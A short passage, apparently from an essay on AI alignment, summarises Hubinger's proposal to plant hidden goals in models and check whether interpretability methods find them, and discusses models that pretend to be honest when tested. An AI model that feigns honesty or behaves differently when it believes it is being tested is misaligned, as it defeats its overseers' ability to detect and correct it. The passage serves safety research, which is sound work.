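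Honest behaviour after training on long tasks would be harder to interpret, since a model that was pretending would also behave honestly. Hubinger proposes that researchers deliberately build models with hidden faults of this kind and test whether their methods can find the faults. He also thinks inspecting a model's internal activity need not get harder as models improve, because a more capable model can be better at pretending in a test without being any better at not thinking about the test. Suppose inspectors found 19 of 20 planted goals, with few false alarms, without knowing which models had them. If they then found no hidden goals in a new model, that would be good evidence for Leike's view, as long as the planted goals resembled those that real training produces.
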